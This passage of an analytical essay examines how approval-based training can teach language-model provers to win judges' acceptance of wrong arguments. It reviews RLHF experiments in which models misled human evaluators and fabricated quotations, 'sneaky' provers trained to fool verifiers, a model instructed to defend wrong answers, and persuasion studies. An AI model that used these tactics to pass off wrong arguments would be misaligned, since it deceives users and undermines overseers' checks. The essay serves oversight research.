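The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Careless raters and missed flaws explain some disagreement about what follows from a text, but a good part of it remains when researchers screen out both. Experts can disagree on such cases too. For *WANLI* (2022), which built a large entailment dataset, two of the researchers separately relabeled 80 sentence pairs on which two annotators had disagreed, and they agreed with each other on only 49%. They concluded that a third opinion would rarely "correct" a label and decided not to pay for one.

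Clearer wording improves agreement more. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports that annotators barely agreed on sentence pairs chosen for their ambiguity, with a kappa of 0.12. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with versions that each spelled out one meaning, kappa rose to 0.67. Annotators also recognized the alternative meanings once they saw them written down, marking 97% as plausible, compared with 47% of decoys.

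Asking which meaning is intended would probably resolve the second bridge step, since the inspection manual could settle what "needed attention" means. Many other borderline steps may also be only badly worded. But in approval training the prover chooses the words, and nobody asks what they mean unless the procedure assigns someone to do so. Until someone asks, an ambiguity that a single question could remove still earns reward. And 0.67 is well short of full agreement, even on sentences chosen because they were ambiguous.

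### When the reward depends on the right answer

The second premise describes a design choice that developers can change. Anil and colleagues deliberately rewarded their prover for getting a "yes" from the verifier whatever the right answer was, so that the verifier would learn not to be fooled. Ordinary approval training gives the prover much the same incentive without that purpose. With an answer key, developers can reward the prover only when its answer is right, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their helpful prover. Arguments for wrong answers then get no reward, however convincing they are, so training no longer favors the convincing ones.

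This is the most serious objection to the argument as a forecast, since verifiable rewards are now a standard part of training. The objection probably holds in mathematics and programming, at least for wrong final answers. But there is no answer key for whether a firm knew something, and people want help with questions like that because nobody has the answer yet. An answer key also covers only the final answer, so the prover still earns full reward for a right answer reached through bad steps.

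Habits learned with an answer key can also do harm elsewhere. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct hints in training varied from 10% to 90%. When at least half were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test, because following hints had earned the reward often enough in training. A prover trained on questions with answer keys might similarly learn steps that usually lead to the right answer, such as "signed, so read", and then use them where they lead to a wrong one. This is a guess by analogy, because following a hint is a cruder habit than relying on a doubtful inference, and larger models may behave differently.

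Developers could reward reasons as well as verdicts by having judges score each item on a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers this approach and describes a problem it calls linguistic reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. The survey lists ambiguous and underspecified criteria as the main cause. One common form is padding, where a model writes longer answers with little content because a criterion asks for completeness.

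A criterion such as "each step follows from the ones before it" has the same ambiguity as the judges' original question. More specific criteria should still leave fewer steps borderline, as Weir and colleagues' long checklist seems to have done. The survey also suggests checking a model's claimed reasoning steps separately and watching for rubric scores that drift away from human preferences. With either check, the reward would partly reflect why an argument passed.

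### Where the flaw has to be

The third premise can be proved if "invalid" has its strict meaning. Suppose that an argument's premises are true and every step is strictly valid. Then the first intermediate conclusion is true, and so is each later conclusion, including the final claim, because each follows from true statements. So if the premises are true and the final claim is false, some step must be invalid.

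The bridge steps would fail the strict test even if the firm had known everything, as would most arguments in ordinary language, so an overseer who counts strictly invalid steps learns nothing about which conclusions are false. Under everyday entailment, by contrast, small doubts add up over a chain, so the conclusion can be false even though no step broke the rules, and in that case the premise is false.

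The argument needs only a weaker premise, which holds under either standard. If a proof's premises are true and its final claim is false, then at least one step had true inputs and a false output, which makes it a *failing step*. Whether a step failed depends on the facts, so judges don't have to agree on a standard of inference to say that one did. In the bridge example, if the engineer read the report, believed it and told nobody, the fourth step failed. If the cable needed only a coat of paint, the second step failed. The argument's remaining premises then concern how often judges accept failing steps, and the selection arithmetic stays the same.

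This repair does not cover words whose meaning is itself in dispute. Suppose the engineer knew and the directors did not. If "the firm" means anyone who works there, the fourth step has a true premise and a true conclusion, and the final claim is true in that sense. If it means the directors, the step fails. Whether the step holds has an answer once somebody chooses one meaning and uses it in both the step and the final claim. The danger is that a judge accepts the step because an employee counts as the firm, and somebody then uses the conclusion in a lawsuit where only directors count.

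In some remaining cases, no meaning is better justified than another, as when people disagree about how many spectators are "many". An argument that ends in such a claim is disputable but not exactly wrong. Approval training would concentrate unresolved disagreement in these cases, which is less bad than hidden error but still a problem for a reader who takes the claim as settled.

The premise also assumes that the starting statements are true. A prover can start from a false one, for example by misquoting the report, and then every step may be valid. Judges who have the report can catch a misquotation quickly. When judges can't check the sources, false starting statements may be an easier way to win approval than borderline steps.

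### Errors that nobody notices

The fourth premise is close to true by definition, since a plain error is one that nearly every judge rejects. The substantive claim is that the invalid steps judges accept are mostly borderline, and this need not be true. A *shared error*, a mistake that all or nearly all judges make, earns a prover in training more approval than a step that splits them.

Suppose plain errors still make up 90% of the wrong arguments and borderline steps 9%, while the last 1% contain a shared error that judges accept 95% of the time. After two rounds, borderline steps account for 67% of the wrong arguments and shared errors for 27%. After four rounds, shared errors lead by 59% to 41%, and their share keeps growing. On these figures, the concentration in borderline steps is real but temporary. Judges accept shared errors more often than borderline steps, which dominate for a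 while only because they started out nine times as common.

People who look for shared errors in AI systems do find them. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes a contest in which ten participants searched a large collection for images that an image classifier had probably mislabeled. Human raters then judged the images. At least two-thirds of the raters gave the same clear answer on about 6,560 images, and all six classifiers the researchers tried misclassified 710 of those. The classifiers were variants of one design, so they probably shared more blind spots than a panel of people would.

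A better reply is that shared errors don't last as long as borderline steps once people start checking. When one person notices a shared error and explains it, everyone else can see it, and it becomes a plain error. Judges can discuss a borderline step and still disagree, because they already understand what they disagree about. If developers keep finding shared errors and teaching the judges to reject them, the prover loses its best option and is left with the next best, borderline steps.

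Borderline moves may also be useful on more subjects. A misconception that every judge holds about bridge cables helps only in arguments about bridge cables, while treating "probably" as "therefore" works on nearly any subject. A prover trained on many subjects might therefore lean toward borderline steps more than the arithmetic above suggests. Nobody seems to have tested that, although Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Some errors that judges share may also apply across subjects, such as failing to notice that four fairly safe steps make a rather unsafe chain.

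This problem may not arise when the judgment is clear-cut. Anil and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When there was none, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier remained reliable even when the researchers froze it and optimized the prover's messages against it. Their theoretical results also assume that training could find a perfectly complete and sound verifier. That assumption is reasonable for this task because a patch of pixels either is a plus sign or isn't. There may be no such verifier for a borderline inference like "the engineer knew, so the firm knew".

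### Arguments with true conclusions

Honest arguments need borderline steps too. An investigator who rightly concludes that a firm knew about a defect will almost certainly have inferred what people knew from what they signed and read. Finding a borderline step therefore doesn't show that the conclusion is false or that the prover is hiding something.

The selection arithmetic can include these arguments. Suppose half of the prover's arguments have true conclusions, and 40% of those use a borderline step. Judges accept any argument with a borderline step half the time, and arguments that reach true conclusions without one 95% of the time. The wrong arguments are as before. The table gives each group's share of everything the prover writes.

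| Argument | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conclusion, no borderline step | 30% | 65.9% | 81.0% |
| True conclusion, borderline step | 20% | 23.1% | 15.0% |
| False conclusion, plain error | 45% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| False conclusion, borderline step | 5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

Approval training reduces wrong arguments here from 50% of the total to 4%. Borderline steps also become rarer in arguments for true conclusions, because the prover does better with a clean argument when it has one. Weak moves become concentrated in borderline steps mostly because plain errors disappear, while wrong arguments with borderline steps stay at about 4% to 6% of the total.

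But among arguments with a borderline step, one in five is wrong both before training and after each round. Judges accept the right and wrong ones equally often, so their verdicts can't help tell them apart. Among arguments without a borderline step, the share that is wrong falls from 60% to 0.4%. A reader should therefore give an argument with a borderline step from this prover an 80% chance of being right, not the 96% that applies to its arguments overall.

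This depends heavily on the assumption that judges accept borderline steps equally often whether or not the conclusion is true. They may do a little better, for instance because a true conclusion fits other things they know. If they accepted borderline arguments 60% of the time when the conclusion was true and 50% when it was false, the share with true conclusions would rise slowly, from 80% to 85% after two rounds.

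Real training also compares arguments more directly than this table does. The method Soubki and colleagues used scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. On a question where the prover sometimes finds a clean argument for the right answer, a borderline argument for the wrong answer will usually score lower. Weak moves should therefore be most concentrated in borderline steps on questions where the prover rarely finds an argument that most judges accept. Those will often be the hard questions, where people depend most on the prover's help.

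### People who write to fool a model

Some evidence comes from research in which the roles are reversed, and people look for sentences or images that an AI system gets wrong. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, explain why such a search may turn up disputable cases. A standard penalty for a model's answer to a question adds a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people who give each answer to a measure of how divided the people are. As the model improves, the first part shrinks to zero, so a search for the largest penalty will find the questions that divide people most. Li and Michael suggest that human writers who use tricks to fool a model may produce "strange, ambiguous, or disputable inputs".

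The clearest support comes from an experiment that filtered existing questions instead of having people write new ones. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to remove entailment questions that a given model answered easily. They repeated this with 18 models. The stronger the model, the less human annotators agreed on the remaining questions, while agreement was consistently high on the questions removed first. Selecting against a strong model was enough to collect disputed questions, as the fifth premise requires. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining questions were ambiguous, merely difficult or mislabeled.

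The results are suggestive where people did the searching. In the image contest, raters reached no two-thirds majority for either "yes" or "no" on 38.5% of the 10,668 submitted pairs of image and label. More than half of the disputed "bird" labels were in this group. But the raters did not judge an ordinary sample of images for comparison, so nobody can say how much of this disagreement came from the search. Rewording the raters' question also changed the result for 36% of the images they judged twice. The *Defuse* project (2021) found a similar but slight effect with machine-generated images, where people agreed a little less about those that a classifier got wrong.

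*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the closest match to entailment steps. Crowd workers read a short passage and wrote a statement meant to fool a model about whether it followed. Other people then checked each statement that fooled the model. They confirmed 62% in the first round and about 49% in the next two rounds, which used stronger models. So as the models improved, people endorsed a smaller share of the apparent successes. Some of the rejected statements were plain mistakes by the writer, and the passages and the pay also changed between rounds.

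Other results point the other way. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), people wrote 2,175 examples to fool a German hate-speech detector, and a second person's labels agreed closely with the writers' (kappa 0.83). Many of the 208 disagreements came from unclear definitions, such as whether migrants from the United States count as a protected group. After the checks in *Adversarial NLI*, an expert flagged only 3% to 4% of the remaining examples as ambiguous or debatable. That figure is uncertain, because *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) found that annotators hardly agreed on which examples were ambiguous or debatable (kappas of 0.19 and 0.32).

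Li and Michael think the checking may have removed too many disputable examples, because a model trained only on the checked data was far too confident on questions that divide people. They also say the writers may have avoided such questions from the start and chosen clear mistakes instead.

The reversed roles further limit the analogy, probably making it understate the problem. A writer who fooled the model with a disputable statement earned a bonus only if other people then confirmed the statement, so writers had a reason to avoid disputable ones. A prover in approval training is rewarded as soon as its judges accept its proof, and no second group checks the judges.

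## What experiments on provers and persuasion show

When questions have an answer key, researchers can withhold it during training and use it afterwards to check the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models are small by current standards, but the experiment is probably still the most direct test of how approval training affects human verdicts.

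### Training on approval

One of the two tasks was answering questions about texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. A language model chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it to get high scores from a reward model. They tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies.

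The other task was programming, which had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests supplied with the problem.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They covered 250 questions per task, with outputs from before and after training, and didn't know which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Those judging answers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

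| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

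Approval rose by 6 to 14 points even though the share of correct outputs barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question-answering item had only two options, so the model was defending the same wrong answer both times. Only its argument had changed, and evaluators accepted the new argument far more often. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, even though Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who did badly during practice, especially those who agreed blindly.

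This is good evidence that training makes the kinds of argument judges accept more common. But false acceptance would also rise if the prover had moved to shared errors or forged quotations instead of borderline steps. The evaluators gave one verdict on each output, so the rates alone don't show which happened.

### Which flaws got through

Before training, the model's case for a wrong answer often undermined itself, for instance by defending one option and then ending in support of the other. Its causal fallacies were obvious, and evaluators frequently spotted them. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies subtler. Some of the examples look like a move from plain errors to steps that many judges accept, though a handful of examples can't show how common this was.

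Other examples have little to do with inference. In a case about funding for open-access journals, the trained model fabricated a quotation full of economic estimates, and an evaluator approved the answer partly because of the statistics. Wen and colleagues list only the question and the two options as the model's training input, and a model arguing about a text it hasn't seen can hardly avoid making things up. They also describe arguments that picked out real fragments of the text, which is hard to reconcile with that input unless the model had seen the text in earlier training. An invented quotation is a false starting statement, not an invalid step, so part of the rise in false acceptance probably falls outside the argument about borderline steps.

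The evaluators also had only three minutes, while most people need about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, so someone who approved a wrong answer may never have reached the relevant page. The right answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, so careful readers could usually settle these questions. Many of the accepted flaws may therefore have been hard to find in three minutes without being borderline.

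The programs show a similar shift toward flaws that the evaluators' methods missed. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and the evaluator could easily see where it went wrong.

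Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key as the reward, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance grew much less than under approval training. This supports the premise that the problem arises when the reward depends on acceptance alone. However, the arguments in question answering were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

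### A verifier that learns from its mistakes

In Wen and colleagues' experiment the reward stayed fixed while the prover learned to exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues also published their experiment in 2024, but they retrained the judge as well, using school maths problems with known answers. The judge was a small language model, the verifier, typically with about a thousandth of the computing power behind it that the prover had. Training went in rounds:

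1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover then trained against this verifier in one of two roles, chosen at random for each problem. The *helpful* prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the *sneaky* prover for incorrect ones.
3. Both models went back to their starting state, and the new solutions joined the verifier's training material for the next round.

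Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers to fool the verifier, and the attackers generally needed more training to succeed against versions from later rounds.

The sneaky solutions also changed. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes and non sequiturs. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of each small portion of the later ones, and the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low. The later solutions were mostly sound, with one badly flawed part. The argument predicts that flaws will be concentrated like this, but in a borderline step that keeps judges divided. The flawed step here was apparently not borderline, because GPT-4 could still see the flaw when it looked at the right portion. The step was probably just hard to find among sound ones.

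In one late example, two friends need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution is correct until the result of the division, which it gives as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has them buy four gallons instead of three. Anyone with a calculator would catch this. Another solution mistranslated the problem's words into equations, which is much closer to the bridge argument's jump from "needed attention" to "unsafe". School maths rarely requires a prover to interpret ordinary language, so it offers few chances for borderline steps.

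Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, but the evidence comes from a pilot they call "potentially flawed". Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden part of it. The main study had 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgments, but it did not include the sneaky solutions.

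In a variant of the experiment that is closer to approval training, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, although it had started out fairly good at these problems. They then retrained the verifier on the resulting solutions and repeated the process, and the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. So a reward for acceptance alone can ruin a prover's accuracy, and a verifier that learns from past deceptions can delay this, though this verifier could learn from them only because an answer key identified them.

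### The legibility tax

Rewarding only correct answers would avoid the collapse, but it makes solutions harder to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover this way, it wrote longer solutions, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, most of all on questions the prover could not reliably solve.

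The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, but the prover was less accurate than one trained only on correctness (about 60% against 80%, according to Kim and Lee). This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. A developer who wants arguments that people can follow may have to accept more wrong answers, at least with this method.

Kim and Lee's 2026 version of the game tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* trains only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer, writes convincing proofs of wrong ones so that the verifier learns to reject such proofs. Kim and Lee call the game *decoupled* because correctness and checkability no longer compete within one model.

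Kim and Lee's solver got 57.0% of 1,024 school maths problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs got only 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Because the work is divided, a faithful translator must argue for a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee handle this by reversing part of the reward, so that the translator gains from writing a more convincing proof than usual when the solver is right and loses from doing so when the solver is wrong. But this requires an answer key. Without one, the translator would earn reward for making any conclusion convincing, as the prover does in the bridge example. The decoupled game may therefore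 remove the legibility tax in mathematics, but the premise about acceptance may still hold elsewhere.

### Provers with instructions to deceive

More recent work tests stronger models, though without training them. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) introduced a protocol in which a prover backs its answer with three to five smaller claims. A verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim that looks weakest, which the prover must then defend. In most runs, an answer fails if the verifier has not accepted it within twelve turns.

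Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, used this protocol for a stress test on 198 graduate-level science questions. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and told it to defend a plausible wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it without being told of the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6%. When Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defense should stay convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs, or 9%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

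The same verifier did worse with honest mistakes. In ordinary runs, Sonnet's first answer was wrong on 47 of the 198 questions, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) unchanged. Seven cases are few, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones, whereas honest mistakes fall mainly on hard questions.

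On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, this pair's verdicts were useless, because the verifier accepted 32% of wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones. In a stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the verifier accepted 73% of right answers but also 37% of wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when questions are too hard for a verifier, it may challenge only the claims it partly understands. If so, a weak step is least likely to be challenged where the verifier knows least, which again need not be where competent judges disagree.

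These runs show that instructions alone do not make a prover very good at fooling a weaker model. They don't test the premise about training, and a low acceptance rate before training is only weak reassurance. In the invented example of selection, acceptance also began at 9.5%, and it tripled after one round. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against automated judges of mathematical answers. They multiplied how often the model already produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it, and found that the flaw with the highest product was reinforced first.

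Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a person using a protocol of this kind would accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. The proof requires checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements. If it breaks any of them, checking one at random has at least a 1% chance of finding the problem. A reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 successful checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. The inference "the engineer knew, so the firm knew" has no such list of requirements, and nobody can say how likely a question is to expose the flaw. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude contested judgments from their guarantee.

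### Persuasion without a proof

Persuasion studies use human judges, often with much stronger models than Wen and colleagues had. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy position before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had spent about eight hours of paid time researching the topics and could earn cash prizes.

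The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate ones for 75%. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

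If judges respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a prover trained to win approval can do so with false starting statements and has less need of borderline steps. In a chain like the bridge argument, every extra step gives a judge another chance to object, whereas in a conversation about policy each extra claim can serve as a separate reason to agree. A prover that can choose the form of its argument might therefore do better with many separate reasons than with a chain.

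But the people in these conversations were not judging proofs, and a view about policy can't be checked against a correct answer. Most of the AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The fading would matter little in approval training, where a verdict usually counts as soon as the judge gives it.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used questions that had right answers. It paid people to answer two-option quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to steer them toward either the right answer or the wrong one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when the partner was a human who earned money for succeeding. Some people would have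 picked the wrong answer without any persuasion, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either one alone. Claude was also better at steering people to right answers, but only by about 3.5 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues think the AI may have won by expressing more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues found no support for this explanation in their own conversations, where the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Judges who notice that a prover is unreliable may become warier of it, which would slow the selection of convincing errors. Neither study tested this, because neither trained a model on the verdicts it won.

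### Verdicts on single steps

None of these experiments measured how many judges accept each step of a plain-language proof, and no known study has done so for a prover trained on approval. The closest data come from *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by the research organization Ought (2020). Ought's staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and each smaller claim with quotations, much like an entailment tree, and another expert added quotations that supported the opposite conclusion. Participants saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true.

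The main analysis covers 49 arguments with 207 steps and about 7.5 judgments per step. Participants' estimates for the same step varied widely. They leaned toward acceptance, with average estimates above 50% for most steps, even those whose conclusions the experts thought false. Some true conclusions struck nearly everyone as obviously true, but no false conclusion produced comparable agreement. These results fit the premise that judges disagree about some steps, and they suggest that invalid steps can win considerable support.

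It does not show that the division would last. Ought thought the spread was a sign that the task was unclear, and changed the instructions slightly along the way. 7.5 judgments are also too few to distinguish a borderline step from one that most judges accept. Ought's own staff wrote the arguments, without any training to select them, and may have been better at arguing for true claims than for false ones.

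Ought examined the false claims that its judges accepted. It counted a claim as accepted if, for every step, roughly three-quarters of that step's judges thought its conclusion was more likely than not. Of the 25 false claims, 9 passed. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight a step was too complex, so at least seven had both problems. Ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed in only three. In this small sample, steps that were hard to check contributed to more of these errors than steps that people could read in different ways.

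One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and judges didn't notice that nothing connected this excitement to the politics. The expert arguing against the claim couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

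## Several raters, averages and majority votes

A developer who worries that one rater is too easily convinced will probably hire more raters. What the prover learns then depends on how the developer combines their verdicts.

### Averaging

Suppose a panel of *n* raters is drawn at random from a population in which a share *p* accepts a given step, and the reward for the step is the share of the panel that accepts it. Each rater accepts with probability *p*, so the expected reward is *p* whatever the panel's size, while the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In the invented figures, 60% of judges accept the second bridge step, from "needed attention" to "unsafe", so its expected reward is 0.60. The standard deviation is 0.49 with one rater, 0.22 with five and 0.10 with 25.

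Training covers many thousands of arguments, so most of the noise from individual raters would cancel out even with a small panel. A larger panel helps the prover learn faster which steps the population of raters likes, but it doesn't change which steps those are. If the population accepts borderline steps ten times as often as plain errors, the ratio will still be ten after the developer hires another twenty raters.

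More raters help if the alternative is one fixed, lenient rater. In the threshold model, the lenient rater accepted a borderline step, one with no clear support either way, with probability 0.73, and a well-supported step with probability 0.99. A prover that faces only this rater gains about a third more reward when it replaces the borderline step with the well-supported one. The strict rater accepted the borderline step with probability 0.27 and the well-supported step with probability 0.95. Averaging the two raters gives 0.50 and 0.97, so the same replacement nearly doubles the reward.

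A prover trained against one fixed rater can also learn to exploit that rater's unusual readings. If one rater in ten takes "signed" to mean "read and agreed with", a step that relies on this reading earns an average of 0.1 across all raters, but it may earn 1 every time if the fixed rater is one who reads it that way. Sending each argument to a new randomly chosen rater would solve this with almost no extra rating, since the expected reward is the same as a panel's average.

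Some developers may also want to average over the steps of an argument, which is riskier. The four bridge steps have a mean acceptance rate of 0.71, but only about 25% of judges accept all four. If the prover adds four obvious steps that 99% of judges accept, the mean rises to 0.85 even though the bridge steps are no stronger.

### Majority voting

Under majority voting, a step earns the full reward if more than half of the panel accepts it and nothing otherwise. The usual argument for this rule is Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors decide independently and each is right with a probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the jury grows. If each is right with a probability below one half, it falls toward 0. So if 60% of judges accept an invalid step, each judge is right with probability 0.4, and a larger jury is more likely to accept the step.

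| Share of judges who accept the step | Expected reward, average | Expected reward, majority of 5 | Expected reward, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Majority voting removes plain errors well, and a large panel also removes most steps that only a clear minority accepts. But it rewards the prover mainly for getting each step past the halfway mark, and very little for convincing the remaining skeptics once a step has a comfortable majority. With 25 raters, raising a step's acceptance rate from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.39 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under averaging. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 adds only 0.02.

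Majority voting also changes the mix of wrong arguments that get through. In the earlier selection example, single verdicts let through 45 of the 900 wrong arguments with plain errors and 50 of the 100 with borderline steps. A majority vote of five lets through about one with a plain error and still 50 with borderline steps. The total falls from 95 to about 51, but the share that rests on a borderline step after one round of training rises from 53% to about 98%.

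Developers can also set the acceptance threshold above one half. Ought's threshold of roughly three-quarters would usually block the second bridge step if the panel were large. The prover would then do best with steps that a little more than three-quarters of judges accept. The strictest rule requires every rater to accept.

### Every step wins and nobody agrees

A vote on each step can approve an argument that no voter accepts. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who co-own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

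| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects a different premise, so each premise wins two to one, while all three reject the conclusion. The majority verdicts contradict each other even though each employee is consistent. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit call the general version the *discursive dilemma* and prove that every voting procedure that shares certain basic features with majority voting can run into it.

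The same thing can happen to a three-step argument if each of three judges rejects a different step. It also happens to the bridge argument. At the invented rates, a majority vote of 25 judges would pass its four steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.85, 1.00 and 0.94. If judges' verdicts on different steps are independent, all four steps pass about 78% of the time. Yet only about 25% of judges accept all four, and a panel of 25 voting on the whole argument would pass it about 0.3% of the time.

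When a conclusion depends on two premises, a majority of raters can accept each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion, and adding raters can make this conflict more likely. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) considers a population in which 33% of people accept both premises, 33% accept only the first, 33% accept only the second and 1% accept neither. The chance of a conflict is 22% for a panel of three, 62% for eleven and 91% for 31. List proves that it approaches certainty as the panel grows whenever each premise has majority support in the population and fewer than half of the people accept both.

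How often this would happen with real judges depends on why they disagree. If they differ only in leniency, 60% of them accept the whole bridge argument, and one panel of 25 passes it about 85% of the time by either method.

Taking a majority vote on each step gives the prover an incentive to split up its doubtful inferences. Suppose the prover jumps straight from "the engineer signed the report" to "the firm knew", and a quarter of judges would accept the jump. A panel of 25 would almost always reject it. If the prover spreads the same doubt over four steps, different judges object to different steps, and each step wins a majority. The rule doesn't limit how many such steps an argument may contain.

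When judges vote on whole arguments, a prover can still rely on one borderline step, but seldom more. If judges' verdicts are independent across steps, a majority will accept the argument only if the steps' acceptance rates multiply to more than one half. One step at 0.60 can pass if the others are almost beyond dispute, but two steps at 0.70 give 0.49, which is too low.

### Which vote is more often right

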